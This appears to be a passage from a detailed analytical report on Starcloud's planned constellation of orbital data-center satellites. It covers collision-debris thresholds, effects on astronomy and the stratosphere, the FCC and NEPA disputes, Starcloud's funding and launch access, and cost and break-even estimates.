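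Companies sometimes answer such concerns by pointing to the size of space. SpaceX calculated that its system would occupy 0.005 percent of the volume of its chosen orbits, according to the Center for Space Environmentalism (2026), which opposed SpaceX's application. The center correctly replied that the risk depends on how often paths cross, just as cars collide at intersections even though they fill only a small part of a city's streets.

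### Could the debris keep growing?

A collision creates fragments, which can hit other satellites and create more. Air drag removes fragments over time. If collisions produce them faster than drag removes them, the amount of debris keeps growing even if nobody launches anything that could add to it except replacement satellites. Lewis (2026), in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, calculates how many satellites a constellation can have before this happens. For satellites that cannot maneuver, the critical number at a given altitude is

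N = 4π · a³ · V₀ · ρ · C_D · (A_f/m_f) / (N₀ · W · V · σ)

The top of the fraction describes how quickly drag removes fragments. It contains the orbit's radius a, the orbital speed V₀, the air density ρ, the drag coefficient C_D and the fragments' area per kilogram, A_f/m_f. The bottom describes how quickly collisions produce fragments. There, N₀ is the number of fragments per breakup heavy enough to destroy another satellite, which Lewis sets at 112. W corrects for the fragments' elongated orbits, V is the impact speed and σ is the target area that a satellite presents to a fragment. Larger satellites have a larger σ, so fewer of them can fly safely.

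Lewis then adjusts the formula for satellites that maneuver and for those that are climbing, descending or dead. Lewis makes the generous assumptions that maneuvers never fail and reduce collisions to 1 percent of the original rate, that only 1 percent of satellites break down, and that the orbits contain no other satellites or debris.

Starcloud's constellation would stay below the runaway threshold if its satellites were the size of Starcloud-1, which Lewis lists at 50 kg and 0.225 square meters. It would slightly exceed the threshold if the satellites had twice that mass and area, and clearly exceed it if they matched one of today's Starlink satellites, at 575 kg and 37 square meters.

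Starcloud's working satellites would be much larger than the Starlink satellite in Lewis's model. According to Boley and colleagues, Starcloud gave a possible area of 1,320 square meters per satellite in a letter to the FCC dated 17 September 2026. For a nearly flat satellite, NASA's averaging method halves this to about 660 square meters. In the debris report, Starcloud gives an area of 0.221 square meters per kilogram. If both figures describe the same design, each satellite would weigh about three tons and have 18 times the Starlink satellite's average area.

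This shows that good maneuvering and 99 percent reliability are not always enough to prevent runaway debris, and Starcloud has published no comparable analysis of its full system. But it does not prove that Starcloud's satellites would set off runaway debris. Most of their area would be thin panels, which a fragment might pierce without breaking up the satellite, whereas Lewis's formula counts the whole area as a target. Large, light satellites also fall sooner when they fail. The model predicts what would happen over an unlimited time, but not how fast the debris would grow.

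### Approval in stages

The Secure World Foundation wants the FCC to require such an analysis, covering the combined collision risk and the expected success of disposal. It also wants the FCC to let Starcloud expand only after a first group of satellites has met clear targets. In May, Christensen and Shi summed up the approach as "partial grants, no waivers and phased authorizations".

The foundation does not say how large the first stage should be, but the disposal target suggests a rough size. If 299 satellites in a row came down as planned, the FCC could be 95 percent confident that the success rate was at least 99 percent. Confirming 99.9 percent with the same confidence would take 2,995 in a row. The results would come only after the satellites' five-year working life, unless Starcloud retired some early as a test.

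A wait that long would leave Starcloud without enough satellites in orbit for its deal with Crusoe, which starts in 2032. The FCC could shorten the wait by basing its decision on the next stage on earlier signs of trouble, such as breakdowns, missed maneuvers and failures during the first checks. That seems a sensible compromise, because the FCC can stop a company from replacing its satellites but cannot remove the fragments of a collision at 850 km, which would stay in orbit for decades.

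It is unclear whether Starcloud has answered the foundation directly. SpaceX has proposed a partly staged approach for its own system. After the FCC asked for missing information about debris, SpaceX offered in a letter of 29 May 2026 to begin below 600 km, where it had analyzed the collision risk in detail, and to provide more information later. Starcloud's lowest proposed altitude is 600 km, but the company could make a similar offer by starting with its lowest shell, where a dead satellite would probably fall out of orbit within a year or two.

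## The dispute over astronomy and the atmosphere

On 13 April 2026 the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to deny Starcloud's application in its current form or, failing that, to wait for an independently verified study of how the whole system would affect optical, infrared and radio astronomy. The satellites would reflect sunlight, radiate heat and leak radio noise. The society also worries about the metal they would leave in the atmosphere when they burn up.

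The society could calculate little because Starcloud had not given the size of its satellites. The society cites its own earlier petition against SpaceX for several of its claims, but the two systems would use significantly different orbits. About half of SpaceX's satellites would fly at an inclination of roughly 30 degrees and spread all around the Earth, while Starcloud's would stay near the line between day and night.

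### Satellites that stay in sunlight

A satellite spoils a visible-light image when the sky is dark at the telescope but the Sun still shines on the satellite. Most satellites in low orbits enter the Earth's shadow within an hour or two of sunset. Starcloud's satellites would rarely enter it, so the society expects them to leave streaks in images "at all hours".

That is an overstatement for most observatories. The satellites stay in sunlight, but the Earth's rotation carries the telescope away from them. A satellite on the day-night line at 600 to 850 km drops below the horizon once the Sun is 24 to 28 degrees below it, which happens 1.6 to 1.9 hours after sunset near the equator at an equinox. Astronomers mostly observe more than 30 degrees above the horizon, and the satellites would leave that part of the sky within about 40 minutes of sunset, before it was fully dark.

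The problem would be worse in winter, because Starcloud's ring would pass overhead around 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. all year, and the winter sky is dark or nearly dark at those times. At 30 degrees latitude, about that of the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, the satellites would be above the horizon for roughly one to two hours of full darkness at each end of a midwinter night. Boley and colleagues found that beyond 60 degrees latitude, part of such a ring would be visible throughout the long winter night. The society's phrase "all hours" is accurate there, and some Antarctic telescopes would be affected.

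The hours around twilight are also valuable to astronomers. Asteroids that orbit closer to the Sun than Earth never appear far from it in the sky, so astronomers have to look for them soon after sunset or shortly before sunrise. *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin* (2026) concludes that sun-synchronous satellites cause a disproportionate share of bright streaks, during "the very observing periods most important for wide-field astronomical surveys".

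### How bright they might be

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, a scale on which higher numbers mean fainter objects and a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness. The faintest stars visible to the naked eye are about magnitude 7. The International Astronomical Union recommends that satellites be fainter than this, and sets a stricter limit for higher orbits because satellites there move more slowly across a detector. At Starcloud's altitudes the limit is 7.1 to 7.5.

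Boley and colleagues estimate a satellite's brightness by treating it as a matte sphere:

V = −26.77 − 2.5 log₁₀[(2ζ/3π²) · ((π − φ) cos φ + sin φ)] + 5 log₁₀ R + kχ

V is the satellite's magnitude, and −26.77 is the Sun's. ζ is the satellite's area multiplied by the share of light it reflects, which the paper sets at 0.2. φ is the angle between the Sun and the observer as seen from the satellite, R is the distance in meters, and kχ is the dimming by the atmosphere, about 0.15 for a satellite overhead. If a Starcloud satellite has the 1,320-square-meter area the company mentioned to the FCC and is 725 km overhead at sunset, the formula gives a magnitude of about −0.4. Only two stars in the night sky, Sirius and Canopus, are brighter. The satellite would have to be more than a thousand times fainter to meet the recommendation.

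This value is a rough reference. The sphere matched the average brightness of early Starlink satellites, but Starcloud's would be mostly flat panels. An array that faces the Sun appears nearly edge-on from directly below, so it could look much fainter than a sphere, but it could also flash when it reflects sunlight at the right angle. The astronomer John Barentine told Sky & Telescope that SpaceX had released too little technical detail for anyone to calculate the brightness of its satellites. Astronomers now know the area of Starcloud's satellites, but not their shape, their materials or how they would turn. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* gives magnitudes of −7 to −5.5, but for arrays 4 km across, like the station Starcloud no longer plans to build.

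Boley and colleagues also estimated how many satellites would be visible from 30 degrees north on a December evening if the sphere model were right. About 7,100 of Blue Origin's 51,600 satellites would appear brighter than magnitude 5, as would about 1,700 of Cowboy Space's 20,000. A typical sky has about 500 stars that bright. They did not model Starcloud, but scaling their counts to 88,000 satellites gives roughly 7,500 to 12,000 that bright while the ring is above the horizon.

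### Making large satellites darker

In its application, Starcloud promises "established brightness mitigation measures" but does not describe them, according to the *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications* (2026). The law organization Earthjustice filed the petition in July for DarkSky International, Environment America and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility. DarkSky, which campaigns against light pollution, says Starcloud answered its critics by offering more transparency, license conditions, phased deployment and further study, all of which would come after approval.

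The established measures for dimming satellites come mainly from Starlink. SpaceX covers the Earth-facing side of its satellites with a film that reflects sunlight away from the ground, and it adjusts the angle of the solar panels. These measures have made the satellites fainter, but most are still brighter than magnitude 7, as the American Astronomical Society (2026) told the FCC in its reply to SpaceX on 23 March. For its data centers, SpaceX is testing ways to shade the radiators and solar arrays or turn them slightly away from the Sun, and it calls magnitude 7 a goal.

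If Starcloud's satellites have 18 times the average area of a current Starlink satellite and equally dark surfaces, they would be about three magnitudes brighter at the same distance and angle. Starcloud would also have fewer ways to darken them. It cannot shade an array that has to collect sunlight, and turning the array 20 degrees away from the Sun would reduce its power by 6 percent. Black paint would make a radiator less visible but would also absorb more sunlight, so engineers usually give radiators a white or mirrored coating.

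The measures also depend on Starcloud being able to control its satellites. Boley and colleagues estimate that about 1 percent of Starlink satellites fail in orbit. At that rate, about 880 of Starcloud's satellites would fail. A failed satellite can tumble, and its panels then reflect flashes of sunlight in uncontrolled directions.

### How many satellites telescopes can tolerate

Even satellites too faint for the naked eye leave bright trails in a large telescope's images. In *Large or bright satellite constellations* (2026), Hainaut, an astronomer at the European Southern Observatory, calculated how much of an image these trails would spoil. The calculation uses the average number of sunlit satellites in each patch of sky and how fast they would cross it. It counts each trail as a strip 5 arcseconds wide across the whole image, or wider for very bright satellites. A second model estimates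 how much satellite light the air scatters across the sky. Hainaut adapted it from a model for moonlight and checked it against the Moon and stars.

The study compares a conventional camera on Europe's Very Large Telescope (VLT) with the much wider camera at Rubin. In Rubin's camera, a trail that is too bright creates parallel ghost trails in neighboring detectors, so a small increase in brightness can ruin far more of the image. The table gives the losses about an hour and a half after sunset. The lower figure is for images taken straight up, and the higher figure is for images taken toward the Sun, 30 degrees above the horizon.

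| Satellites | Image area lost, VLT | Image area lost, Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 64,526 at magnitude 7 | 0.1–0.6% | no figure |
| 1 million at magnitude 7 | 6–16% | 1–3% |
| 1 million at magnitude 6 | no figure | 39–100% |
| 1 million at magnitude 5 | no figure | 100% |

Hainaut treats 3 percent as the most an observatory should lose, because the VLT loses about that much to equipment faults. Losses stay below that limit only if fewer than about 100,000 satellites are in orbit, all no brighter than magnitude 7. Rubin would lose 3 percent to 2,000 satellites of magnitude 6, and 30 percent to 20,000.

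Starcloud's 88,000 satellites and the 15,000 already active would together exceed the limit of 100,000, even if all were faint enough. But Hainaut derived that limit for satellites spread around the Earth. Starcloud's would cluster in the twilight sky and leave the middle of the night mostly clear, so the losses would be higher at some hours and near zero at others. The study makes the same simplification for SpaceX's dawn-dusk satellites, spreading them around the Earth for the calculation despite stating that they would be above the horizon only in twilight.

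The concern that satellites will brighten the sky background is weaker, provided they are faint. In Hainaut's model, scattered light from about 60,000 satellites at magnitude 7 adds roughly 0.01 percent to the natural brightness of the sky, and a million add 0.1 to 0.2 percent. DarkSky and its partners warn of disturbed sleep, disoriented birds and declining insects, but much of their evidence concerns lamps on the ground, which can be far brighter. Their cultural argument applies even if the background stays dark, as long as the satellites are visible. Pacific navigators steer by the rising and setting points of particular stars, and thousands of moving lights could make those stars harder to pick out.

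### Heat and radio noise

No coating can solve the problem that the satellites' heat would cause for infrared telescopes. A radiator at 27 to 57°C emits most strongly at wavelengths of 9 to 10 micrometers, within one of the few infrared ranges that pass through the atmosphere. Astronomers use this range to study young stars and planets from the ground. In its reply to SpaceX, the society points out that hot objects cannot physically be made faint in the thermal infrared. Starcloud's satellites would also keep emitting infrared light in the Earth's shadow.

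The society's comments focus on the radiators that cool the chips, but the solar arrays would give off more heat. In the example of a 227-kilowatt satellite, the 940-square-meter array absorbs more than a megawatt of sunlight and turns about a quarter of it into electricity. The array gives off the rest as heat, more than three times as much as the radiators shed. How much of that heat reaches a telescope depends on which way the panels face.

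Neither the society nor Starcloud has published a calculation of the effect on infrared telescopes. SpaceX says there are no widely accepted limits for satellites in the infrared and proposes to develop some with the National Science Foundation. As with reflected light, the satellites would not affect observatories away from the poles in the middle of the night.

Researchers have measured radio noise from satellites, but not from orbiting data centers. Any electronic device leaks some radio waves, including at frequencies it is not meant to use. Di Vruno and colleagues (2023) used LOFAR, a European radio telescope, to detect such leakage from Starlink satellites between 110 and 188 MHz, far below the frequencies Starlink uses for its internet service. Bassa and colleagues (2024) later found that second-generation Starlinks leaked up to 32 times as strongly. The American Astronomical Society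 (2026) cited the 2023 study in comments on another matter in January 2026.

The society infers from this that 88,000 powerful computers would create a "prohibitive noise floor" for radio telescopes. That is possible but unproven, because leakage depends more on shielding and circuit design than on computing power. Starcloud could measure the leakage from a finished satellite before launch and give the FCC the result. The society wants the FCC to study the combined interference before waiving the processing round.

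### Metal in the stratosphere

The society calculates that a fifth of the 88,000 satellites, or 17,600, would burn up in the atmosphere each year. At two to three tons each, that would be 35,000 to 53,000 tons of material a year.

Scientists have already found metal from spacecraft in the stratosphere, which contains most of the ozone. *Metals from Spacecraft Reentry in Stratospheric Aerosol Particles* (Murphy et al., 2023), which the society cites, reports measurements of individual particles made with a mass spectrometer on a NASA research aircraft. About 10 percent of the larger sulfuric acid particles contained aluminum and other metals in proportions that matched spacecraft alloys. The paper estimates that planned satellites could raise this share to as much as half.

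The society says such particles can seed clouds and make the upper atmosphere less transparent. Murphy and colleagues measured the metals but not these effects, and described the consequences as unknown.

Maloney and colleagues (2025) used a climate model to estimate how the metal might affect the atmosphere. They assumed that re-entering satellites would release 10,000 tons of alumina (aluminum oxide) a year, which they thought possible by 2040. In the model, the particles gathered mainly at high latitudes, warmed parts of the upper atmosphere by up to about 1.5°C, and slowed the winds around the South Pole by about a tenth. Such changes could affect the ozone layer, but they are not a forecast of warming at the surface.

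Starcloud alone could reach that level. If aluminum made up 30 percent of its satellites' mass and all of it burned, they would produce 20,000 to 30,000 tons of alumina a year. If only a third of the aluminum formed fine particles, the figure would be 7,000 to 10,000 tons. Starcloud has not said what its satellites would be made of, and researchers are unsure how much of a satellite turns into particles or how large those particles are. The company could use less aluminum, but making its satellites burn more completely to protect people on the ground would leave more metal in the atmosphere.

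SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), which defends the company's own application, relies on two European Space Agency studies that found the effect negligible compared with other human activities. The society replied that several peer-reviewed studies published since then, including those by Murphy and Maloney, point to potentially hazardous changes. The research is still at an early stage. In 2026, Wing and colleagues published a measurement of the lithium plume from a single Falcon 9 rocket stage that made an uncontrolled re-entry.

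### Rocket exhaust

Starcloud would also have to launch 17,600 replacements a year. At 100 tons per rocket, that would take about 350 to 530 flights a year. Rockets that burn carbon-based fuels leave soot in the stratosphere, where there is little rain or other weather to remove it. The soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it.

DarkSky and its partners cite a 2010 analysis by Ross and colleagues, which found that after a decade of 1,000 rocket launches a year, the soot would disturb the Earth's energy balance about as much as ordinary aviation does. Starcloud's plan would involve a third to a half as many launches a year. The comparison is uncertain because Starship is much larger than the rockets of 2010 and burns methane, which may produce less soot per ton of fuel. SpaceX quotes a 2022 government report that put the effect of rocket launches on total ozone at much less than 0.1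 percent, but that figure was based on the launch rate at the time.

### Does the FCC have to review the environmental effects?

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the effects of major decisions before making them. An agency may still approve a harmful project after studying its effects. In their July petition, DarkSky International, Environment America and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility ask the FCC to pause all applications for orbital data centers and study them together, because the projects' effects would add up.

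SpaceX answers that NEPA does not apply in space. In 2023, Congress exempted decisions whose effects lie "entirely outside of the jurisdiction of the United States", and SpaceX argues that this covers satellites in orbit and on their way down. The FCC proposed a rule to the same effect in 2025 but had not adopted it when Earthjustice filed the petition. PEER, one of the three petitioners, points out in its *Reply to Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to comments* (2026) that the exemption depends on where the effects occur, not on where the activity takes place. PEER has the better argument on the wording of the law, because people in the United States would see the satellites and the metal would spread through the stratosphere above the country.

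SpaceX's second argument is stronger. Under rules from 1986, the FCC presumes that a satellite license has no significant environmental effect unless an objector shows extraordinary circumstances. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's refusal to require an environmental review for second-generation Starlinks. The petitioners rely on a 2008 case in which the same court faulted the agency for dismissing evidence that communications towers harm migratory birds. They also cite a 2022 Government Accountability Office finding that the FCC had not explained why its presumption suits large constellations.

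The Starlink case does not settle the question for Starcloud, because the FCC made its decision in 2022, before Murphy and Maloney published their results, and the satellites were much smaller. But the petitioners would have a difficult case in court. In *Seven County*, the 2025 decision they quote on the purpose of NEPA, the Supreme Court also told judges to defer to agencies on how far a review has to go.

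Some of their evidence is also thin. PEER wrote in March that metal from satellites would probably have a serious effect on the Earth's magnetic field, which birds use to navigate, but in the July petition, PEER and its partners called this possibility "speculative".

SpaceX adds that the FAA already reviews the effects of launches. PEER agrees that two agencies should not study the same thing, but replies that the FAA does not examine what satellites do once they are in orbit.

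The society wanted SpaceX to pay for a study of the harm to publicly funded telescopes, but did not ask for a NEPA review in that case. In Starcloud's case, it also complains that the application contains no environmental assessment.

The FCC has several less drastic options. It has previously directed satellite companies to coordinate with the NSF, and the petitioners suggest license conditions such as a brightness limit of magnitude 7, caps on radio leakage and approval in stages. The FCC's recent statements about light are inconsistent. In April 2026, it wrote that efforts to reduce light pollution weigh in the public interest. In July, when it approved a test satellite that reflects sunlight to the ground, it said that regulating the effects of satellite light was outside its authority (Zhang, 2026, *FCC Approves Reflecting Satellite Opposed by Astronomers*). It took the same position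 on SpaceX's data centers in November.

The companies argue that orbital data centers are better for the environment overall. Starcloud says it would avoid "the constraints of terrestrial deployment", and SpaceX claims that computing in orbit would save land, cooling water and electricity from the grid. Those savings are real while the satellites operate, but the companies' comparison excludes the effects of manufacturing, launches and re-entries. A 2025 study found that launch emissions with current technology would outweigh any carbon savings, according to Sky & Telescope. A NEPA review would have to set the savings against the harm and compare the plan with alternatives, including a smaller constellation.

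## March to October 2026: funding, launches and cost

Starcloud raised most of its funding while the FCC was considering its application. Johnston told GeekWire in December 2025 that the company had raised about $34 million, enough for at least two more launches. On 30 March 2026 it announced another $170 million, at a valuation of $1.1 billion. On 21 August it added $250 million, at a valuation of $2.3 billion, which brought the total to $450 million.

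### Who invested, and when Nvidia joined

The venture capital firm Benchmark led the first part of the March round and co-led the second with EQT Ventures, according to Via Satellite's *Starcloud Raises $170M to Fund Orbital Data Center Plans* (2026). Smaller investors included Y Combinator, NFX, 776 Ventures, the electronics maker Monolith Power Systems and Dennis Muilenburg, a former chief executive of Boeing. Manhattan West, also a smaller investor in March, led the August round. Because the $2.3 billion valuation includes the new money, the August investors bought about 11 percent of the company.

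Nvidia appears to have bought its first shares in August. The press release (Starcloud, 2026) lists it among the new investors, along with Cisco Investments, Cedar Capital, Goanna Capital and Standard Capital. Reports had called Starcloud "Nvidia-backed" well before that, but the companies' earlier ties were of other kinds. Nvidia made the chip on Starcloud-1 and was working with Starcloud on its space module. Factories in Space's *Starcloud (Lumen Orbit)* mentions that Nvidia had also accepted the company into Inception, its support program for start-ups.

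Johnston said that Nvidia invested because of the data from Starcloud-1 and had examined the technology more closely than any venture capital firm, according to Payload's *Starcloud Announces $250M Series A Extension*. The investment is a meaningful endorsement of the engineering but weaker evidence for the business, because Nvidia can profit from selling chips for orbit whether or not Starcloud makes money. As of May, Starcloud had not disclosed any revenue, according to Sacra, which researches private companies for investors.

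### Plans and bookings

Starcloud has booked shared flights in 2027 for two Starcloud-2 satellites of 8 kilowatts each, Dina reported. The company's goal of 20 gigawatts is 1.25 million times the 16 kilowatts the two would have together.

Each Starcloud-2 weighs 450 kg, and the first is due to fly on a Falcon 9 in January 2027, according to *Starcloud has ordered Starlink lasers for a network of orbital data centers*. Besides Nvidia chips, it will carry a server from Amazon's cloud business and a bitcoin-mining computer, The American Bazaar reported. Its customers will include US government agencies.

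Starcloud-2 is supposed to generate 8 kilowatts, about 100 times as much as its predecessor, which would put Starcloud-1 at around 80 watts. Starcloud-1's H100 draws up to 700 watts at full load, so the chip can probably run at full speed only in short bursts, on battery power.

Starcloud's schedule has slipped repeatedly. The company once expected Starcloud-2 to be fully operational in 2026. In March it still planned to launch in October, according to Particle.news' *Starcloud Raises $170 Million at $1.1 Billion Valuation for Orbital Data Centers*. Sacra reported that Crusoe planned its first deployments with Starcloud for late 2026, but the delay has presumably pushed those back.

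Starcloud-3, the design for mass production, has changed more. In October 2025, Johnston was talking about 100-kilowatt satellites by 2027, according to TBPN Digest's *Star Cloud founder defends space-based GPU compute* (2025). In McKinsey's interview *The case for data centers in space*, Johnston describes a satellite with about 200 kilowatts of power that weighs about three tons and is due in 2028, but could slip to 2029 or 2030. Since December, the planned power has doubled and the planned weight has risen by half, so each kilogram would have to deliver a third more power than in the December design and almost four times as much as in Starcloud-2.

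Starcloud still plans to build the giant station from the white paper, as Starcloud-4, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit*. The FCC application is for satellites of similar size and mass, so the station would need separate permission.

Starcloud is setting up production lines for Starcloud-3 in a 100,000-square-foot (about 9,300-square-meter) factory in Woodinville, Washington. To maintain 88,000 satellites, the company would have to build 48 a day. The unfolded solar arrays from one day's satellites would cover more than four times the factory's floor area. Woodinville can probably supply the early batches, but the full system would need much more manufacturing space, at Starcloud or its suppliers.

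Starcloud announced that it has also ordered more than 50 laser terminals from SpaceX, two each for at least 25 satellites. Each terminal carries up to 25 gigabits a second over up to 4,000 km. That is a quarter of the speed van Berkel assumed for links between satellites, but ample for text. The order shows that Starcloud intends to launch more than the two satellites it has booked, though it has not announced launches for the others.

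Under another launch agreement, Firefly Aerospace's Elytra spacecraft is to carry a Starcloud prototype called SC-1 to lunar orbit in 2028, according to Boyle (2026) in *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*. The prototype is meant to demonstrate data processing near the Moon. The mission may bring in business and experience, but it won't test mass production or cheap launches.

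### Falcon 9 fills up

Starcloud said it would spend part of the August money on booking future launches, which have become hard to get. SpaceX has told at least seven spacecraft companies that it has no room on Falcon 9 until 2028 or 2029, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's satellite ambitions squeeze out rivals reliant on its rockets* (2026). About 79 percent of Falcon 9 missions in the first seven months of 2026 carried SpaceX's own Starlink satellites, up from 54 percent in 2020. The price of a Falcon 9 launch has risen from around $54 million in 2013 to $74 million, so the whole August round would pay for three launches.

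SpaceX plans to replace Falcon 9 with Starship, but there is no firm retirement date. *Goodbye, Falcon 9* (Dinner, 2026) reports that SpaceX has told NASA it intends to end commercial Falcon 9 flights in 2028 and would then keep only a few missions, such as those to the International Space Station. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, has said the change depends on Starship "flying reliably several times per week". Starlust's *SpaceX plans on 'winding down Falcon' once Starship becomes operational* reports that Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, has said Falcon 9 might stop flying in 2030 or 2032.

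Small satellites may lose access to launches sooner. SpaceQ's *SpaceX's rideshare freeze* reports that SpaceX has stopped taking bookings for shared flights scheduled after late 2028, although SpaceX has made no official statement. The freeze should not affect Starcloud's two booked satellites if they are ready on time.

The Starcloud-3 satellite is designed to launch on Starship. By weight alone, a Falcon 9 could lift eight of them, but at $74 million a flight, each would cost more than $9 million to launch.

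Other rockets offer little help for now. Blue Origin's New Glenn exploded on its launch pad in May and will not fly again before the end of the year. It can carry 45 tons, but Blue Origin has shelved its work on reusing the upper stage, according to Forethought. Without that reuse, Forethought sees no way for New Glenn to match Starship's expected cost. United Launch Alliance's Vulcan has not flown since February because of a booster problem, and Rocket Lab is still developing its Neutron rocket.

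### Starship's progress

Starship has two stages, a booster and an upper stage that is also called Starship. The upper stage first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on the rocket's 14th test flight, and released 26 Starlink satellites, but an engine had shut down early and SpaceX cut the mission short, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test, booster fails to return* (2026).

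On the next flight, on 13 November, SpaceX tried to catch both stages with the mechanical arms on its launch tower. It had caught boosters three times before, but never the new, larger version. The booster came down in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, according to AsiaOne's *SpaceX's Starship soars into orbit after double catch thwarted* (2026). The upper stage released another 26 satellites. The arms caught it the next day, the first such catch of a stage returning from orbit, according to PBS News' *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms* (2026).

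This greatly improved Starcloud's prospects, because low launch prices depend on reusing the upper stage many times. SpaceX still has to show that it can refly the stage without long repairs. Musk has called a reusable heat shield the "biggest remaining problem", and engineers can now examine one that has come back from orbit intact enough to land. SpaceX plans to begin Starship launches from Florida within a few months. Johnston expects the rocket to be available to customers in the second half of 2028.

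### Relying on a competitor

Even if Starship becomes reliable, it may have little room for Starcloud's satellites. SpaceX has promised NASA a lunar lander, which will take dozens of refueling flights and tests, and it has its own satellites to launch. It said in the prospectus for its June stock offering that it "may prioritize our own launch payloads" over customers' payloads. A satellite executive told Reuters that if demand for AI comes anywhere near SpaceX's projections, SpaceX would give up immense profits by launching anything other than its own data centers.

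SpaceX's data-center satellite, AI1, will have about the same computing capacity as Starcloud-3 and could enter mass production at the end of 2027, Deutscher reports. Starcloud would then be asking SpaceX for launches that SpaceX could use for its own competing satellites. Starcloud also buys its lasers from SpaceX and may send its customers' data through Starlink.

Other companies have taken more drastic steps to secure launches. Payload reports that Portal Space Systems bought an entire Falcon 9 for a 2028 mission, and that Cowboy Space, which also plans orbital data centers, is developing its own rocket. Starcloud has not announced anything similar. Its best protection may be that SpaceX has a commercial reason to keep some outside customers, and that Blue Origin, although it is also planning its own data centers, will want customers once New Glenn is flying again.

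### How many launches 88,000 satellites need

At three tons each, 88,000 satellites weigh 264,000 tons. Starship is supposed to carry at least 100 tons, or about 33 satellites, so launching them all would take 2,640 flights. With each satellite working for five years, keeping all 88,000 in service would take 528 replacement flights a year.

Falcon 9 flew 165 times in 2025. Even if each flight had carried the rocket's maximum of about 25 tons, Starcloud would need to launch 13 times that total every year.

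The number of flights depends on the payload. SpaceX expects a later version of Starship to carry 200 tons, which would halve the total to 1,320 flights, or 264 a year. But rockets carry less to a near-polar orbit at 600 to 850 km than to the low orbits for which companies usually quote payloads, because they have to climb higher and gain no speed from the Earth's rotation. If the payload were 75 tons, Starcloud would need 3,520 flights, or 704 a year. The folded satellites also have to fit inside the rocket, and Starcloud has not published their dimensions.

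The FAA's approvals for Starship's launch sites allow 145 flights a year in total, according to Forethought. If Starcloud used all of those flights, each carrying 100 tons, it could maintain about 24,000 satellites, a little more than a quarter of its planned system. Forethought thinks the FAA will probably raise the limit, since the current US administration wants to speed up launch licensing.

### The cost on the ground and in orbit

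Forethought released the most detailed public cost model for orbital data centers in May 2026. It compares the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years on the ground and in orbit. The table shows its scenario for a grid-connected data center and its middle scenario for orbit, with launches at $100 per kilogram.

| Item | On the ground | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing hardware | $25.6 billion | $25.6 billion |
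| Power | Equipment and electricity bills | Solar panels |
| Cooling | About $3 billion | About $0.7 billion, for radiators |
| Housing | Land, permits and a building | The body of the satellite |
| Launch | None | About $4.3 billion |
| Upkeep | Staff, repairs and taxes | No repairs, but 38 percent more hardware and launches, apart from chips |
| Working life, apart from chips | 20 years | 5 years |
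| Total for five years | $37.6 billion | $35.0 billion |

The launch cost in the table is a rough calculation that leaves out the extra 38 percent. Forethought expects 145 flights to launch about half a gigawatt. If each flight carried 150 tons, which Forethought assumes for a reusable Starship, the satellites would weigh about 43 kg per kilowatt.

At a launch cost of $100 per kilogram, a data center in orbit costs about 7 percent less than a grid-powered one on the ground. The orbital total rises to $48.2 billion at $250 per kilogram, well above any of the ground scenarios, and falls to $30.3 billion at $50, though the $250 scenario also assumes heavier satellites and the $50 scenario lighter ones. Forethought concludes that orbit and ground cost roughly the same at about $100 per kilogram.

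Small changes could reverse that result, because chips make up almost three quarters of the orbital cost. The model assumes they cost the same in orbit and on the ground. If adapting and testing them for space added 10 percent, the extra $2.6 billion would eliminate orbit's advantage. A six-month wait for a rocket would do the same, because a tenth of the chips' five-year life would pass before they produced any revenue. The model also leaves out any computing lost to radiation. However, its 38 percent allowance for failed chips is probably too high, which would overstate the cost of orbit.

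Forethought's launch price comes from an estimate of what Starship costs SpaceX. In that estimate, a new rocket costs $90 million, two thirds of it for the booster. If each stage flies ten times, the hardware costs $9 million per flight. Operations and repairs add $5 million, and dividing the total by 150 tons gives $93 per kilogram. With 25 flights per stage, the cost drops to about $51. If SpaceX reused only the booster, the cost would be about $228, and data centers in orbit would be more expensive than those on the ground in this model.

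Starcloud will pay SpaceX's launch price, which could be much higher than SpaceX's own cost. SpaceX has reused a Falcon 9 booster as many as 35 times, yet its prices have gone up. If a launch costs SpaceX $93 per kilogram and it charges customers $500, SpaceX could put a three-ton satellite in orbit for $1.2 million less than Starcloud could. Orbital data centers may therefore make financial sense for SpaceX before they do for Starcloud.

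### Starcloud's break-even price

Starcloud has set itself an easier target. In March the company expected Starcloud-3 to provide power at about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour if launches cost about $500 per kilogram, according to The American Bazaar. It has not published the calculation, and the figures it has given do not support it. Over five years, a 200-kilowatt satellite running all the time would supply 8.76 million kilowatt-hours. The launch alone would therefore cost

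(3,000 kg × $500 per kg) / 8,760,000 kWh ≈ $0.17 per kWh

That is more than three times the 5 cents, and it excludes the cost of the satellite. To reach 5 cents, Starcloud would need launches at $146 per kilogram and a free satellite, or a satellite that worked for more than 17 years. The Crusoe deal's price of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour is even harder to explain, because a satellite would earn $263,000 in five years. Even at Forethought's $51 per kilogram, the launch would take $153,000 of that, leaving $110,000 to build a satellite with more than 800 square meters of solar panels.

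The $500 figure is more plausible as a break-even price for the whole data center. A customer who rents space for chips on the ground pays for the building, cooling and staff as well as electricity. In Forethought's grid scenario, everything except the computing hardware costs $12 billion per gigawatt, or about 27 cents per kilowatt-hour. Starcloud could therefore charge far more than 5 cents and still compete.

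Starcloud's satellites would also be much lighter than those in Forethought's model, at 15 kg per kilowatt instead of about 43. Excluding launch, the middle orbital scenario costs about $30.7 billion per gigawatt, $6.9 billion less than using the grid. At Starcloud's 15,000 tons per gigawatt, orbit would break even with the grid at a launch price of about $460 per kilogram. The break-even price is about $410 against Forethought's cheapest ground option, which generates its own electricity from solar panels and gas.

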